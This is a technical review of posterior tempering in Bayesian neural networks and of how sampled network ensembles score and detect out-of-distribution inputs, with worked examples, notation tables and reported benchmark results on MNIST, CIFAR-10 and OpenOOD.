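q_T(θ) ∝ [p(θ) exp(−L(θ))]^(1/T)

The first is the tempered posterior. The second is called a cold posterior when T is below one and a warm posterior when T is above one. The two are the same when β = T = 1.

The version with T matches the physical free energy for any prior, if the energy of a network is its loss minus log p(θ). It also suits methods that sample networks by simulating a moving particle. In the sampler that Wenzel and colleagues use, each step moves the weights towards lower energy and adds random noise with a variance proportional to T. At T = 0 there is no noise, and a basic version of the sampler is ordinary gradient descent with momentum. Methods that minimise a free energy more often use the version with β, because this version only requires a coefficient on the complexity term. Aitchison (2020) notes this division between the two groups of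 methods in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*.

There are exceptions. *Posterior Temperature Optimization in Variational Inference for Inverse Problems* (Laves, Schlaefer and colleagues, 2021) minimises F_T, up to a constant factor, to reconstruct CT scans from a few X-ray projections. *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2022) adds an extra entropy term with weight γ to the standard objective, which amounts to T = 1 + γ. The distribution is over random multipliers on the hidden units, and each weight has a single value. Trinh and colleagues wanted a wide distribution because the multipliers act like image corruptions during training. On CIFAR-10, a network that started with multipliers of standard deviation 0.32 had a lower NLL than one that started at 0.16, on clean images and at every level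 of corruption.

T and β have different effects at their extremes. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the weights that maximise p(θ) exp(−L(θ)), known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. With a Gaussian prior, finding this solution is the objective of ordinary training with weight decay. Even weights that the data do not constrain take their most likely value under the prior, so the ensemble loses the disagreement that a small β would preserve. As T grows, the posterior keeps spreading instead of returning to the prior, and it can become wider than the prior.

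### The equivalence for Gaussian priors

If the prior is a Gaussian with mean zero, changing the prior variance converts one kind of tempering into the other. Leaving out constants, the logarithm of the tempered posterior with prior variance s² is

−L(θ)/β − ‖θ‖²/(2s²)

and that of a posterior at temperature T with prior variance v is

−L(θ)/T − ‖θ‖²/(2vT)

The two are equal when T = β and v = s²/β, a result that Aitchison gives. Tempering with β = 0.1 and a prior variance of 1 is therefore the same as using T = 0.1 with a prior variance of 10. At β = 10, the matching prior variance is 0.1. (Laves and colleagues write at one point that raising a Gaussian prior to the power 1/T divides its variance by T. It multiplies the variance by T, as their own derivation implies.)

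A search over both the temperature and the prior variance, like the one Laves and colleagues ran, therefore covers the same posteriors with either β or T, provided the ranges are wide enough. The choice between β and T matters when the prior stays fixed. For example, in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) lowered T from 1 to 10⁻⁷ without adjusting the width of the prior. Lowering β over the same range would have produced a different series of posteriors.

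*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) extends the conversion to other priors. If the prior density is bounded, raising it to the power 1/T for a cold temperature gives another valid prior, so every cold posterior is also a tempered posterior with a different prior. The new prior may have a different shape. For example, a Cauchy prior, with density proportional to 1/(1 + θ²), makes very large weights fairly common. At T = 0.5 the density becomes proportional to 1/(1 + θ²)², which makes them much rarer. At T = 2 it becomes 1/√(1 + θ²), whose integral is infinite, so it is no longer a probability distribution.

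### Ranking and calibration in linear regression

A model with two weights shows why the difference matters for detection. Its output is y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, plus noise of variance 1, and each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1. All 99 training inputs are at (1, 0), so the data provide information only about θ₁. The familiar test input is (1, 0) and the unfamiliar one is (0, 0.25).

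For a given β, each of the 99 training examples adds 1/β to the precision of θ₁, and the prior adds 1. The variance of the sampled models' predictions at the familiar input is therefore 1/(99/β + 1). At the unfamiliar input, the variance is 0.25² × 1 = 0.0625 for every β. The last column gives the average prediction at (1, 0) as a multiple of the mean training label.

| Temperature | Variance at (1, 0), familiar | Variance at (0, 0.25), unfamiliar | Average prediction at (1, 0) |
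|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0625 | 0.999 |
| β = T = 1 | 0.010 | 0.0625 | 0.990 |
| β = 10 | 0.092 | 0.0625 | 0.908 |
| T = 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.990 |
| T = 10 | 0.100 | 0.625 | 0.990 |

At β = 1, the sampled models disagree more about the unfamiliar input, as detection requires. At β = 10, they disagree more about the familiar one. The two variances are equal at β = 6.6, so the AUROC for this pair of inputs drops from 1 to 0 as β passes that value. For very large β, the posterior is close to the prior, where the variance at any input is x₁² + x₂², its squared length. The ranking depends only on length, and the unfamiliar input (0, 0.25) is much shorter than the familiar input (1, 0). An unfamiliar input at (0, 1) would have a variance of 1, and no finite β would reverse its ranking. A high β is therefore a problem for detecting unfamiliar inputs on which even untrained networks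 mostly agree.

Under T, the unfamiliar variance is 6.25 times the familiar one at every temperature, so the AUROC is always 1. The ratio of the variances is also independent of temperature beyond this example. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows for linear regression that T leaves the mean of the weight distribution unchanged and multiplies its covariance by T, even under a mean-field approximation. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) gives the same result for regression with Gaussian processes, the distributions over functions that very wide random networks approach.

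Calibration nevertheless changes with T. If the prior and the noise variance are correct, the variances at T = 1 equal the expected squared errors of the average prediction, measured against the true noise-free value. Lowering T to 0.1 makes the variances ten times too small while the errors stay the same. A 95% interval then contains the true value only about 46% of the time. At T = 10, the intervals are more than three times too wide. Changing β instead of T makes the intervals wrong at the familiar input but not at the unfamiliar one.

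The reversal comes entirely from the change in the effective prior. By the Gaussian equivalence, tempering with β = 10 is the same as using T = 10 with a prior variance of 0.1. At T = 1, this narrower prior already puts the variances in the wrong order, with 0.0092 at the familiar input and 0.00625 at the unfamiliar one. Raising T to 10 multiplies both by ten, which leaves their order unchanged.

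### Classifiers and nonlinear networks

In a classifier, the ranking can change with T, because probabilities cannot exceed one. Suppose a cat-dog classifier gives the two classes about equal probability for a familiar photograph. Across the sampled networks, the difference between the two logits has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.1. For an unfamiliar image, the mean is 3 and the variance is 1. The logit difference varies much more for the unfamiliar image, but most of the networks still give one class a probability close to one.

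| | Variance of the probability, familiar photograph | Variance of the probability, unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Original logit variances | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Logit variances multiplied by 10 | 0.043 | 0.084 |

With the original variances, the networks' probabilities vary slightly more for the familiar photograph than for the unfamiliar image. When the variances are multiplied by ten, the probabilities vary about twice as much for the unfamiliar image as for the familiar one. Raising T can therefore improve the ranking in a classifier, but with other numbers it could make the ranking worse.

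Multiplying the logit variances by T is a simplification that is exact when the posterior is Gaussian and the logits depend linearly on the weights. Neither condition holds for a neural network trained as a classifier. Adlam and colleagues point out that in classification, changing the temperature is no longer directly equivalent to changing the prior.

A neural network can also have several separate groups of good solutions, and T changes how the probability is divided among them. Suppose there are two groups, and one has an energy higher by 2 but covers twenty times the volume. At T = 1, the larger group has 20 × e⁻² = 2.7 times as much probability as the other, so the ensemble contains networks from both. At T = 0.1, the ratio is 20 × e⁻²⁰, or about 0.00000004, and the ensemble contains almost no networks from the larger group. If the two groups gave different answers for an unfamiliar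 image, the ensemble would no longer show that disagreement. The average prediction would change too, unlike in linear regression.

### Softmax temperature scaling

Another common technique divides the logits of a trained classifier by a number τ before the softmax. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ng, van der Heide and colleagues, 2024) describes a version proposed by Guo and colleagues in 2017, which chooses τ on a validation set (labelled examples kept out of training) while the weights stay fixed. Values of τ above one make the predictions less confident and values below one make them more confident, but the predicted class never changes.

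Scaling the logits of a single network cannot produce disagreement, since there is still only one network. In an ensemble, scaling changes both the mean and the spread of the logits. If the difference between two logits has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1 across the ensemble, dividing the logits by τ = 2 changes these to 1.5 and 0.25. In the Gaussian case, a posterior temperature of T = 2 would leave the mean at 3 and raise the variance to 2. Trying another τ takes almost no computation, while trying another β or T generally requires new training or sampling.

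With two classes, scaling a single network's logits doesn't change the AUROC of its confidence, because the order of the confidences stays the same, as it did when they were shrunk in the earlier detection example. With more classes, the order can change. Suppose a classifier with ten classes sees two images at τ = 1. For image A, the top logit is 2 above all nine others, which gives a confidence of 0.45. For image B, the top logit is 1 above the second-highest and at least 10 above the rest, which gives 0.73. At τ = 0.25, the confidences become 0.997 for A and 0.982 for B. The order reverses because at a small τ the confidence depends mostly on the gap between the top two logits, which is larger for A, while at τ = 1 the nine other classes together lower A's confidence considerably.

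Ng and colleagues relate the two kinds of temperature mathematically by rewriting a classifier's posterior at temperature T as an ordinary posterior for networks whose softmax uses τ = T, with a modified prior that depends on the training inputs. Networks sampled at T = 0.1 can therefore make predictions with either the original softmax or the sharper one, and the probabilities will differ. However, the best τ for a finished network is not necessarily a good posterior temperature. Ng and colleagues found that they had to fit the temperature together with the weights to get a good one.

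### Notation in other papers

The table converts the symbols in several papers into the notation used here.

| Source | Symbol | What the symbol does | Meaning in the notation used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | β | multiplies the complexity term | β |
| Aitchison | λ | multiplies the complexity term | β = λ |
| Zhang and Randrianarisoa | T | multiplies the complexity term | β = T |
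| Pitas and Arbel | λ | raises the likelihood to the power λ | β = 1/λ |
| Wenzel and colleagues | T | raises likelihood and prior to the power 1/T | T |
| Ng and colleagues | β | raises likelihood and prior to the power β | T = 1/β |
| Trinh and colleagues | γ | multiplies an additional entropy term | T = 1 + γ |

Papers also use the terms differently. Arbel and colleagues call a posterior "tempered" when the temperature applies to both the likelihood and the prior, whereas Cheng and colleagues reserve "posterior tempering" for changes to the likelihood alone. Checking the formula is safer than relying on the name. If the prior has no exponent, the temperature corresponds to β.

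Some published temperatures were unintentional. Wenzel and colleagues list an earlier study that used T = 1/√N for N training examples because of an implementation mistake. With 50,000 training images, that temperature would be about 0.004.

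## How do networks sampled from the posterior flag an unfamiliar input?

Once training has produced a posterior over the weights, detection needs only the predictions of several sampled networks and a threshold. For a classifier with K classes, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw M settings of the weights, θ_1 to θ_M, from the learned posterior.
2. Run the input x through each network. Network m gives class k the probability p_m(k).
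3. Average the predictions to get p̄(k) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(k). This approximates the integral over the posterior, and its most probable class is the ensemble's answer.
4. Compute a score U(x) that should be higher for unfamiliar inputs.
5. Flag x as OOD if U(x) is at least t, and accept the answer otherwise.

The threshold t has to be set using familiar data when the unfamiliar inputs are not known in advance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) describes setting it with in-distribution validation images. With 1,000 such images, placing t at the 50th-highest score raises a false alarm on 5% of them, and on about 5% of later familiar inputs if these follow the same distribution. This does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of the unfamiliar inputs.

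### Scores from the sampled predictions

Five quantities are in common use:

- The maximum probability is the largest p̄(k). A low value is suspicious, so the score is one minus this probability.
- The predictive entropy is H(p̄) = −Σ_k p̄(k) log p̄(k). It is zero when the averaged prediction is certain and log K when all K classes are equally probable.
- The expected entropy is (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m), the average of the networks' individual entropies.
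- The mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the expected entropy. It also equals the average KL divergence from the individual predictions to p̄, so it is zero when all networks agree and positive otherwise.
- The predictive variance is the variance of p_m(k) across the networks, averaged over the classes.

Researchers usually interpret the predictive entropy as total uncertainty, the expected entropy as its aleatoric part and the mutual information as its epistemic part. The table gives these measures for a cat-dog classifier with three sampled networks. Entropies are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

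| Image | Probability of "cat" from each network | Maximum probability | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Blurred animal | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Airplane | 0.99, 0.5, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.268 | 0.425 | 0.160 |

The averaged prediction is the same for the blurred animal and the airplane, so the maximum probability and the predictive entropy cannot distinguish them. The mutual information can, because all three networks give similar, uncertain predictions for the blurred animal, whereas their predictions for the airplane conflict. A threshold of 0.6 on the predictive entropy flags both images, while a threshold of 0.1 on the mutual information flags only the airplane.

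Raina and Schmah also interpret high mutual information as meaning that knowing the label would reveal a lot about the weights. Suppose the three networks start with a posterior probability of one third each and someone labels the airplane "cat". Bayes' rule changes these probabilities to 0.66, 0.333 and 0.007. The KL divergence from the new distribution to the old one is 0.425, which equals the mutual information. Labeling the blurred animal "cat" would leave the probabilities unchanged, because all three networks gave that label the same probability.

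In practice, the variance and the mutual information are nearly interchangeable. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) shows that the variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) ranked test samples by mutual information and by standard deviation. For Bayesian networks and deep ensembles, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.86 to 0.98, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

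Valdenegro-Toro derives a similar decomposition for networks that predict a number instead of a class. If each network predicts a mean and a noise variance, the total variance is the average of the noise variances plus the variance of the means. Two networks that predict 3 and 5, each with a noise variance of 1, have a total variance of 2, half of which comes from their disagreement.

### Why mutual information often disappoints

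Mutual information seems like the natural score for detecting unfamiliar inputs because it excludes uncertainty caused by ambiguity in the familiar data. Raina (2024), in *Logit Disagreement*, notes that predictive entropy confounds the two kinds of uncertainty. Raina's examples include DirtyMNIST, which contains equal shares of ordinary and ambiguous handwritten digits. The predictive entropy of ordinary networks trained on it does not separate the digits well from pictures of clothing, because the networks are also uncertain about many of the digits.

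Mutual information often detects unfamiliar inputs no better than predictive entropy, and sometimes much worse. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine out-of-distribution collections. The average FPR95, where lower is better, was 79% for mutual information, 58% for predictive entropy, and 62% for the entropy of a single network.

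Xia and Bouganis argue that networks can disagree strongly only if they are individually confident. With K classes, the predictive entropy cannot exceed log K, so the mutual information, which measures disagreement, cannot exceed log K minus the networks' expected entropy. Suppose three networks choosing between two classes give the first class probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 for an unfamiliar image, and 0.99, 0.9 and 0.6 for a familiar one. The unfamiliar image should score higher, but its mutual information is 0.055, compared with 0.105 for the familiar one. The predictive entropies, 0.693 and 0.456, are in the right order. Xia and Bouganis found an exception in ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen because a trained network was confident about them. The networks could disagree more on these images, and mutual information detected them best.

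Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) point out in *Position* that disagreement among M networks can add at most log M to the entropy, or 1.61 nats for five networks. Very different degrees of unfamiliarity may therefore produce similar values. More seriously, all the networks may be confidently wrong in the same way, and then every score in the table is low. In their test with five networks trained on CIFAR-10, images of house numbers were concentrated among those with high predictive entropy, but their mutual information was not systematically higher than that of familiar images.

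Li and colleagues object to using epistemic uncertainty itself to flag unfamiliar inputs. As familiar data accumulate, the posterior narrows and the sampled networks disagree less, even though an airplane remains just as unfamiliar to a cat-dog classifier. The objection is weaker when the familiar data leave some weights unconstrained, like θ₂ in the earlier regression model.

Some results are more favourable to mutual information. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, found that it gave the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of three ensemble methods and three OOD collections, but they compared it only with other measures of disagreement, not with predictive entropy. Its AUROC was at most 0.013 higher than that of a score based on squared differences between the predictions. The gap was larger for a score that reacts only when networks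 favour different classes and so misses differences in confidence. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) does conclude that mutual information is more informative than entropy for telling unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images from familiar CIFAR-100 images, but from a single run.

### Disagreement between logits

The softmax can hide large differences between networks. With two classes and the other logit at zero, a logit of 9 already gives a probability of 0.9999, so a logit of 18 barely changes the prediction. Raina therefore measures disagreement before the softmax. Let z_m be network m's logit for the class that the averaged prediction favours, with any negative value replaced by a tiny positive number. Dividing by the total gives each network a share, η_m = z_m / Σ_j z_j, and the disagreement score is

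D = 1 / Σ_m η_m²

If all M logits are equal, D is M. If one network's logit is much larger than the others, D is close to 1. Despite its name, the score is low when the networks disagree, and a low value suggests an OOD input. For example, three networks with logits of 18, 9 and 3 have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so D is 2.2 instead of 3. If the other class has a logit of zero, the three probabilities are about 1.00, 1.00 and 0.95, and the mutual information is only 0.017. Raina also tried the entropy of the shares and the standard deviation of log z_m, which performed almost the same as D.

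Raina trained the networks with Bayes by Backprop and used 500 sampled networks to compute each score. Classifiers trained on MNIST digits and classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs were each tested against four OOD collections. The table gives the averages. "Missed" is the FPR95, which Raina calls a false-negative rate because Raina counts OOD inputs as positives.

| Score | MNIST: AUROC | MNIST: missed | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: missed |
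|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.961 | 22% | 0.930 | 43% |
| Predictive entropy | 0.980 | 11% | 0.941 | 37% |
| Logit disagreement D | 0.978 | 11% | 0.942 | 30% |

Logit disagreement clearly outperformed mutual information, but it outperformed predictive entropy only in the share of missed inputs on CIFAR-10. It also has a theoretical weakness, because adding the same constant to all of a network's logits changes D but not the network's probabilities. If every logit in the example above were higher by 100, D would rise from 2.2 to 2.99. The training labels do not determine this constant, so the score depends partly on the prior and on how training happened to proceed.

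In these experiments, Raina multiplied the complexity term by 0.1, which corresponds to β = 0.1 if the loss is summed over the whole training set. For CIFAR-10, Raina also multiplied the standard deviations of the last layer's weights by 100 at prediction time, to create more variation between the networks. This made the variances of those weights 10,000 times larger, much like applying a very high T to that layer after training.

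### Averaging before the softmax

Raina and Schmah average the logits themselves. Their expected logit vector is ẑ = (1/M) Σ_m z_m, where z_m now contains network m's logits for all classes. The simplest score is the largest entry of ẑ, and a low value suggests an OOD input.

Averaging the networks' logits before the softmax preserves the strength of the evidence for a class. Suppose three networks give the top class logits of 11, 12 and 13 for a familiar image and 5, 6 and 7 for an unfamiliar one, with the only other class at zero. The averaged probability of the top class is almost the same for both images, above 0.9999 for the familiar one and about 0.997 for the unfamiliar one, but the largest expected logit is 12 for the first and 6 for the second.

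The average logits do not show whether the networks disagree. If one network gives two classes logits of 8 and 0 and another gives them 0 and 8, the average is 4 and 4, the same as for two networks that both give 4 and 4. Disagreement still lowers the score, which is the largest expected logit, from the 8 it would be if both networks gave 8 and 0 to 4. If only the last layer has random weights, the logits depend linearly on those weights, so the expected logits are exactly those of a single network with each weight at its mean, and sampling is not needed to compute this score.

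A more elaborate score compares ẑ with the expected logits of the training images. It sums the distance to the k-th nearest training image and the corresponding distance within the closest class, then subtracts the average distance for the other classes. An input therefore scores high if it is far from the training data or about equally close to several classes.

Raina and Schmah tested these scores with small training sets of 1,000 MNIST digits and 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives the average AUROC over four OOD collections. The CIFAR-10 networks started from weights trained on ImageNet.

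| Score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, ordinary network | 0.733 | 0.905 |
| Largest logit, ordinary network | 0.504 | 0.907 |
| Mutual information | 0.904 | 0.687 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.918 | 0.912 |
| Largest expected logit | 0.935 | 0.926 |
| Nearest-neighbour score on expected logits | 0.938 | 0.909 |

The largest expected logit outperformed predictive entropy on all four collections for CIFAR-10, but on only two of the four for MNIST. The Bayesian network's large advantage in detection on MNIST may partly reflect its better classification, since it classified 95.2% of the digits correctly and the ordinary network 88.3%. On CIFAR-10, the two networks' accuracies were within two percentage points of each other, and the Bayesian network's advantage in detection was also small.

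Mutual information did badly on CIFAR-10, which Raina and Schmah attribute to the Gaussian prior. On MNIST, where they used a mixture of two Gaussians, mutual information came close to predictive entropy. But the two experiments also differ in their data, network and starting weights, so they do not isolate the effect of the prior. A posterior that was too narrow could also explain the result. In Raina's earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, which used the same method to set the prior but widened the last layer a hundredfold, mutual information reached 0.930. That experiment also had a larger network and more training data, so it is not conclusive either.

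Xia and Bouganis also obtained their best results from logits. They computed the energy score of Liu and colleagues for each of their five networks and averaged the five values, which lowered the average FPR95 to 43%. They think an ensemble helps because its members make different detection mistakes, and averaging their scores partly cancels these mistakes. This explanation does not require the members to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs.

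### Other ways to build the ensemble

These scores require only a set of predictions, so they work with any method that produces one. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) therefore treat the choice of method and the choice of score as largely separate in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. Bayes by Backprop and IVON fit a single Gaussian to each weight, so their samples all lie around one solution. The alternatives differ in how many solutions they cover and in how temperature affects them.

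Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle with potential energy L(θ) − log p(θ). T divides this whole energy, while β divides only L(θ). HMC gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the samples follow the exact posterior in the long run. It can in principle visit several solutions, though a single run may stay near one for a long time. It also requires an enormous amount of computation. Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, mention ResNet-20, a small image classifier, as an example of the largest networks that researchers had sampled this way.

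Stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo reduces the computation by using minibatches. Its best-known version, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to the ordinary training updates and saves some of the weight settings along the way. The noise variance is proportional to T, as in the sampler of Wenzel and colleagues. To sample a tempered posterior instead, one makes the noise variance proportional to β and multiplies the prior's contribution to each update by β. One run usually explores the region around one solution, and several runs from different starting weights can cover more.

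The Laplace approximation starts from one trained network and covers only that solution. In its variance formula, given earlier, β divides the curvature of the loss and T multiplies the whole variance. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) also stays near one solution. It fits a Gaussian to the weight settings that stochastic gradient descent passes through late in training. The spread of this Gaussian depends on the step size and the minibatches. The training objective has no temperature, but one can multiply the fitted covariance by T before sampling. A variant called MultiSWAG repeats the procedure from several starting points and so covers several solutions.

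Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on at prediction time, so each pass through the network randomly disables different units. The sampled networks are all versions of one trained network and lie around one solution. Balabanov and colleagues write dropout as a distribution over weights and derive its complexity term. With a Gaussian prior and a fixed dropout rate, the only part of this term that training can change is weight decay, so β scales the weight decay. The dropout rate mainly determines how much the predictions vary, and is typically between 0.1 and 0.5 according to Valdenegro-Toro.

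A deep ensemble consists of separately trained networks, which usually end at different solutions. Balabanov and colleagues describe it as a mixture of K very narrow Gaussians, one around each network's weights ω_k. (K is now the number of networks.) For a Gaussian prior with precision λ, the complexity term is

KL(q ‖ p) = constant + (λ/2K) Σ_k ‖ω_k‖² − log K + repulsion

In a deep ensemble too, β affects the members mainly through weight decay. T has no effect on them because it multiplies only the entropy, which is fixed for narrow Gaussians that do not overlap. The members disagree because they start from different random weights and see the training data in different orders, and no temperature controls this disagreement directly.

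The repulsion term is the basis for repulsive-particle methods, which train several networks together and penalise them for being too similar. Balabanov and colleagues bound the term by summing exp(−d²/(8σ²)) over the other members for each network, then averaging over the networks. Here d is the distance between two networks' weights and σ is the width of the Gaussians. With σ = 0.1, the exponential is 0.88 at a distance of 0.1 and only 0.000004 at a distance of 1. Networks whose weights are far apart therefore hardly repel each other, even if they make the same predictions, so some methods apply the repulsion to the predictions instead. Because the term comes from the entropy of q, both β and T multiply it, and a higher temperature pushes the networks further apart.

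Dropout and deep ensembles can also be combined. Balabanov and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks with dropout, and its predictions on CIFAR images were closer to HMC's than a regular deep ensemble's were.

### How many samples, and at what cost?

The random error of a prediction averaged over M networks shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. If a class probability has a standard deviation of 0.4 across the posterior, the error of its average is about 0.09 with 20 networks and 0.02 with 500. Using few networks also makes the estimated mutual information too low. The estimate is always zero with one network and roughly (M − 1)/M times the true value with M networks, so it is about 20% too low with five networks and 0.2% too low with 500. This matters less for ranking inputs, because all the estimates are reduced in about the same proportion, but a threshold set with one value of M cannot be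 reused with another.

The number of predictions per input varies widely between papers. Deep ensembles often have five members because each one needs its own training run. Hofman and colleagues drew 20 predictions per input for methods that sample from one trained network, and Raina and Schmah drew 500.

Each sampled network requires its own pass through the layers whose weights vary, so M networks need up to M times the computation of one. Running the passes in parallel can reduce the elapsed time. Raina and Schmah report prediction times of 0.03 to 0.12 seconds for their Bayesian scores and 0.002 to 0.03 seconds for the other scores. A deep ensemble stores M complete networks in memory, while a mean-field posterior stores two numbers per weight however many samples one draws.

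Making only the last layer random saves computation, because the earlier layers run once per input and only the last layer runs M times. Valdenegro-Toro warns that using fewer Bayesian layers gives poorer uncertainty estimates. If the fixed layers turn an unfamiliar image into features that look familiar, sampling the last layer cannot reveal the difference.

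## How well do posterior ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs in tests?

In *Efficient Variational Bayesian Neural Network Ensembles for Outlier Detection*, Pawlowski, Jaques and Glocker (2017) trained a small network on MNIST digits and tried to detect images from notMNIST, which contains letters in many fonts. They treated the weights visited during noisy training as posterior samples, fitted a Gaussian to each weight, and drew up to ten networks from these Gaussians. An input counted as an outlier if the networks disagreed much more about it than about training images. Separately trained networks detected the letters best. The Gaussian ensemble did slightly worse than Monte Carlo dropout in one training setup and better in another. In the setup where it did worse, its members disagreed roughly a hundred times less than those of the other ensembles. They also tried ordinary mean-field variational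 inference, but report only that it did not perform well. They do not state a temperature.

### Two samplers on CIFAR-10

Later studies sample larger networks. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (Millard, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses sequential Monte Carlo, which maintains a population of networks. In each round, every network moves through weight space for one pass over the training data. The algorithm then weights each network by how well it fits the data, and replaces poorly fitting networks with copies of better ones. Millard and colleagues started from five VGG16 image classifiers already trained on CIFAR-10 and collected 125 networks. They computed the energy score of Liu and colleagues and compared the results with those of one ordinary network, SWAG and a deep ensemble of five. The table gives the AUROC for each OOD collection. LSUN contains photographs of scenes.

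| OOD collection | Single network | SWAG (independent weights) | Deep ensemble | Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.843 | 0.873 | 0.888 | 0.904 |
| LSUN churches | 0.848 | 0.857 | 0.890 | 0.921 |
| LSUN bridges | 0.858 | 0.871 | 0.902 | 0.917 |

Sequential Monte Carlo has the highest AUROC in every row, but it averages 25 times as many networks as the deep ensemble. Its advantage is also less clear when a threshold on the scores determines which images are flagged as unfamiliar. On CIFAR-100, it flagged 59% of the unfamiliar images and 7% of the familiar ones. The deep ensemble flagged 70% and 11%, so the two thresholds were not equally strict.

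Millard and colleagues raise the likelihood to the power 1/T and set T, which is β in this report's notation, to 45,000, the number of training images. The resulting posterior is extremely warm, although they call it cold, and it is so close to the prior that networks drawn from it would classify badly. Their networks classify well because the sampler starts from trained weights and, according to its equations, follows the gradient of the untempered loss. The algorithm uses the temperature only to weight the networks. The validation loss can also rise if the sampler runs for too long, so Millard and colleagues stopped it by hand. The good detection results are therefore not evidence for training with β = 45,000.

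Millard and colleagues attribute the better detection to better calibration. They measured calibration on CIFAR-10 with a different network, a ResNet-20, on which the ECE was 0.050 for sequential Monte Carlo and 0.054 for the deep ensemble. They did not test whether improving a given network's calibration improves its detection.

Samplers often produce successive networks that are too similar. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, address this by writing each weight matrix W as a product PVQ and sampling the three factors. A change to one entry of P then alters a whole row of W, which makes the sampler explore more widely. After sampling, the factors multiply back into a single matrix, so predictions take no more computation than before. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues started from a network sampled by HMC, which aims at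 the exact posterior. The variance of the predictions was 0.063 with the ordinary sampler, 0.105 with the factors and 0.107 with HMC.

Kim and colleagues tested detection with a small ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, scoring images by predictive entropy. The factors raised the AUROC from 0.790 to 0.832 on SVHN and from 0.860 to 0.884 on LSUN. The temperature was apparently T = 1, since they introduce a lower one, 0.01, only for experiments with data augmentation (training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images). Their comparison includes four other samplers but no deep ensemble or ordinary network. The results therefore support the claim that more varied samples help a sampler, but don't show whether the sampler is better than simpler methods. The single VGG16 in Millard and colleagues' study reached 0.953 on SVHN, but the two studies used different networks and training procedures.

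### Building in agreement on familiar data

One can design an ensemble so that its sampled networks agree on familiar inputs and disagree elsewhere. Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *VIKING*, start from the fact that many changes to a large network's weights don't affect its predictions for the training data. For example, a network that computes w₁ · max(0, w₂x) gives the same outputs with weights of 2 and 3 as with 1 and 6. A mean-field approximation varies each weight independently, so it cannot pair a lower w₁ with a higher w₂. It has to keep both standard deviations small to preserve the fit.

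VIKING splits weight space into directions that leave the training predictions unchanged, at least for small steps, and directions that change them. The learned posterior is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ_ker in the first group of directions and σ_im in the second. Training minimises the standard free energy, so β = 1.

If steps along the first group of directions left the training loss exactly unchanged, σ_ker would equal the standard deviation of the prior at any β, as for the unconstrained weights discussed earlier. A lower temperature would then reduce only σ_im. In practice the separation is approximate, because larger steps in these directions can also change the training predictions.

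Fadel and colleagues also examined a CIFAR-10 network trained with IVON and found that the learned standard deviations were nearly identical across all weights, which suggests that IVON had not captured which weights the data constrain. They report state-of-the-art performance for VIKING across several tasks and datasets. VIKING requires more computation in training because it repeatedly solves a large least-squares problem to separate the two groups of directions.

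*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) has a similar goal but doesn't use a posterior. The method adds random noise to the weights of a hidden layer in one trained network. It then refits the next layer by least squares to keep that layer's outputs on a sample of training images close to the original ones. Repeating this with new noise gives an ensemble. The refitted layer cancels most of the noise's effect on familiar images but may not do so on unfamiliar ones, and the networks then disagree. The method has no prior or complexity term, so it has no posterior temperature. Its only temperature scales the logits before the softmax and is fitted on familiar images.

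### Near and far inputs on OpenOOD

Quint tested the method on OpenOOD, a benchmark that fixes the OOD collections for each training set and sorts them into near and far. For CIFAR-10, the near collections are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contains small photographs of other classes. The far collections are MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365, a collection of scenes. All methods used a ResNet-18, and the results are averages over three training runs.

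Three of the baselines are single-network detectors. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes, relative to how much those features normally vary. ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing the energy score. SCOD measures how sensitive the prediction is to weight changes that the training data barely constrain. The Laplace approximation in this test covers only the last layer.

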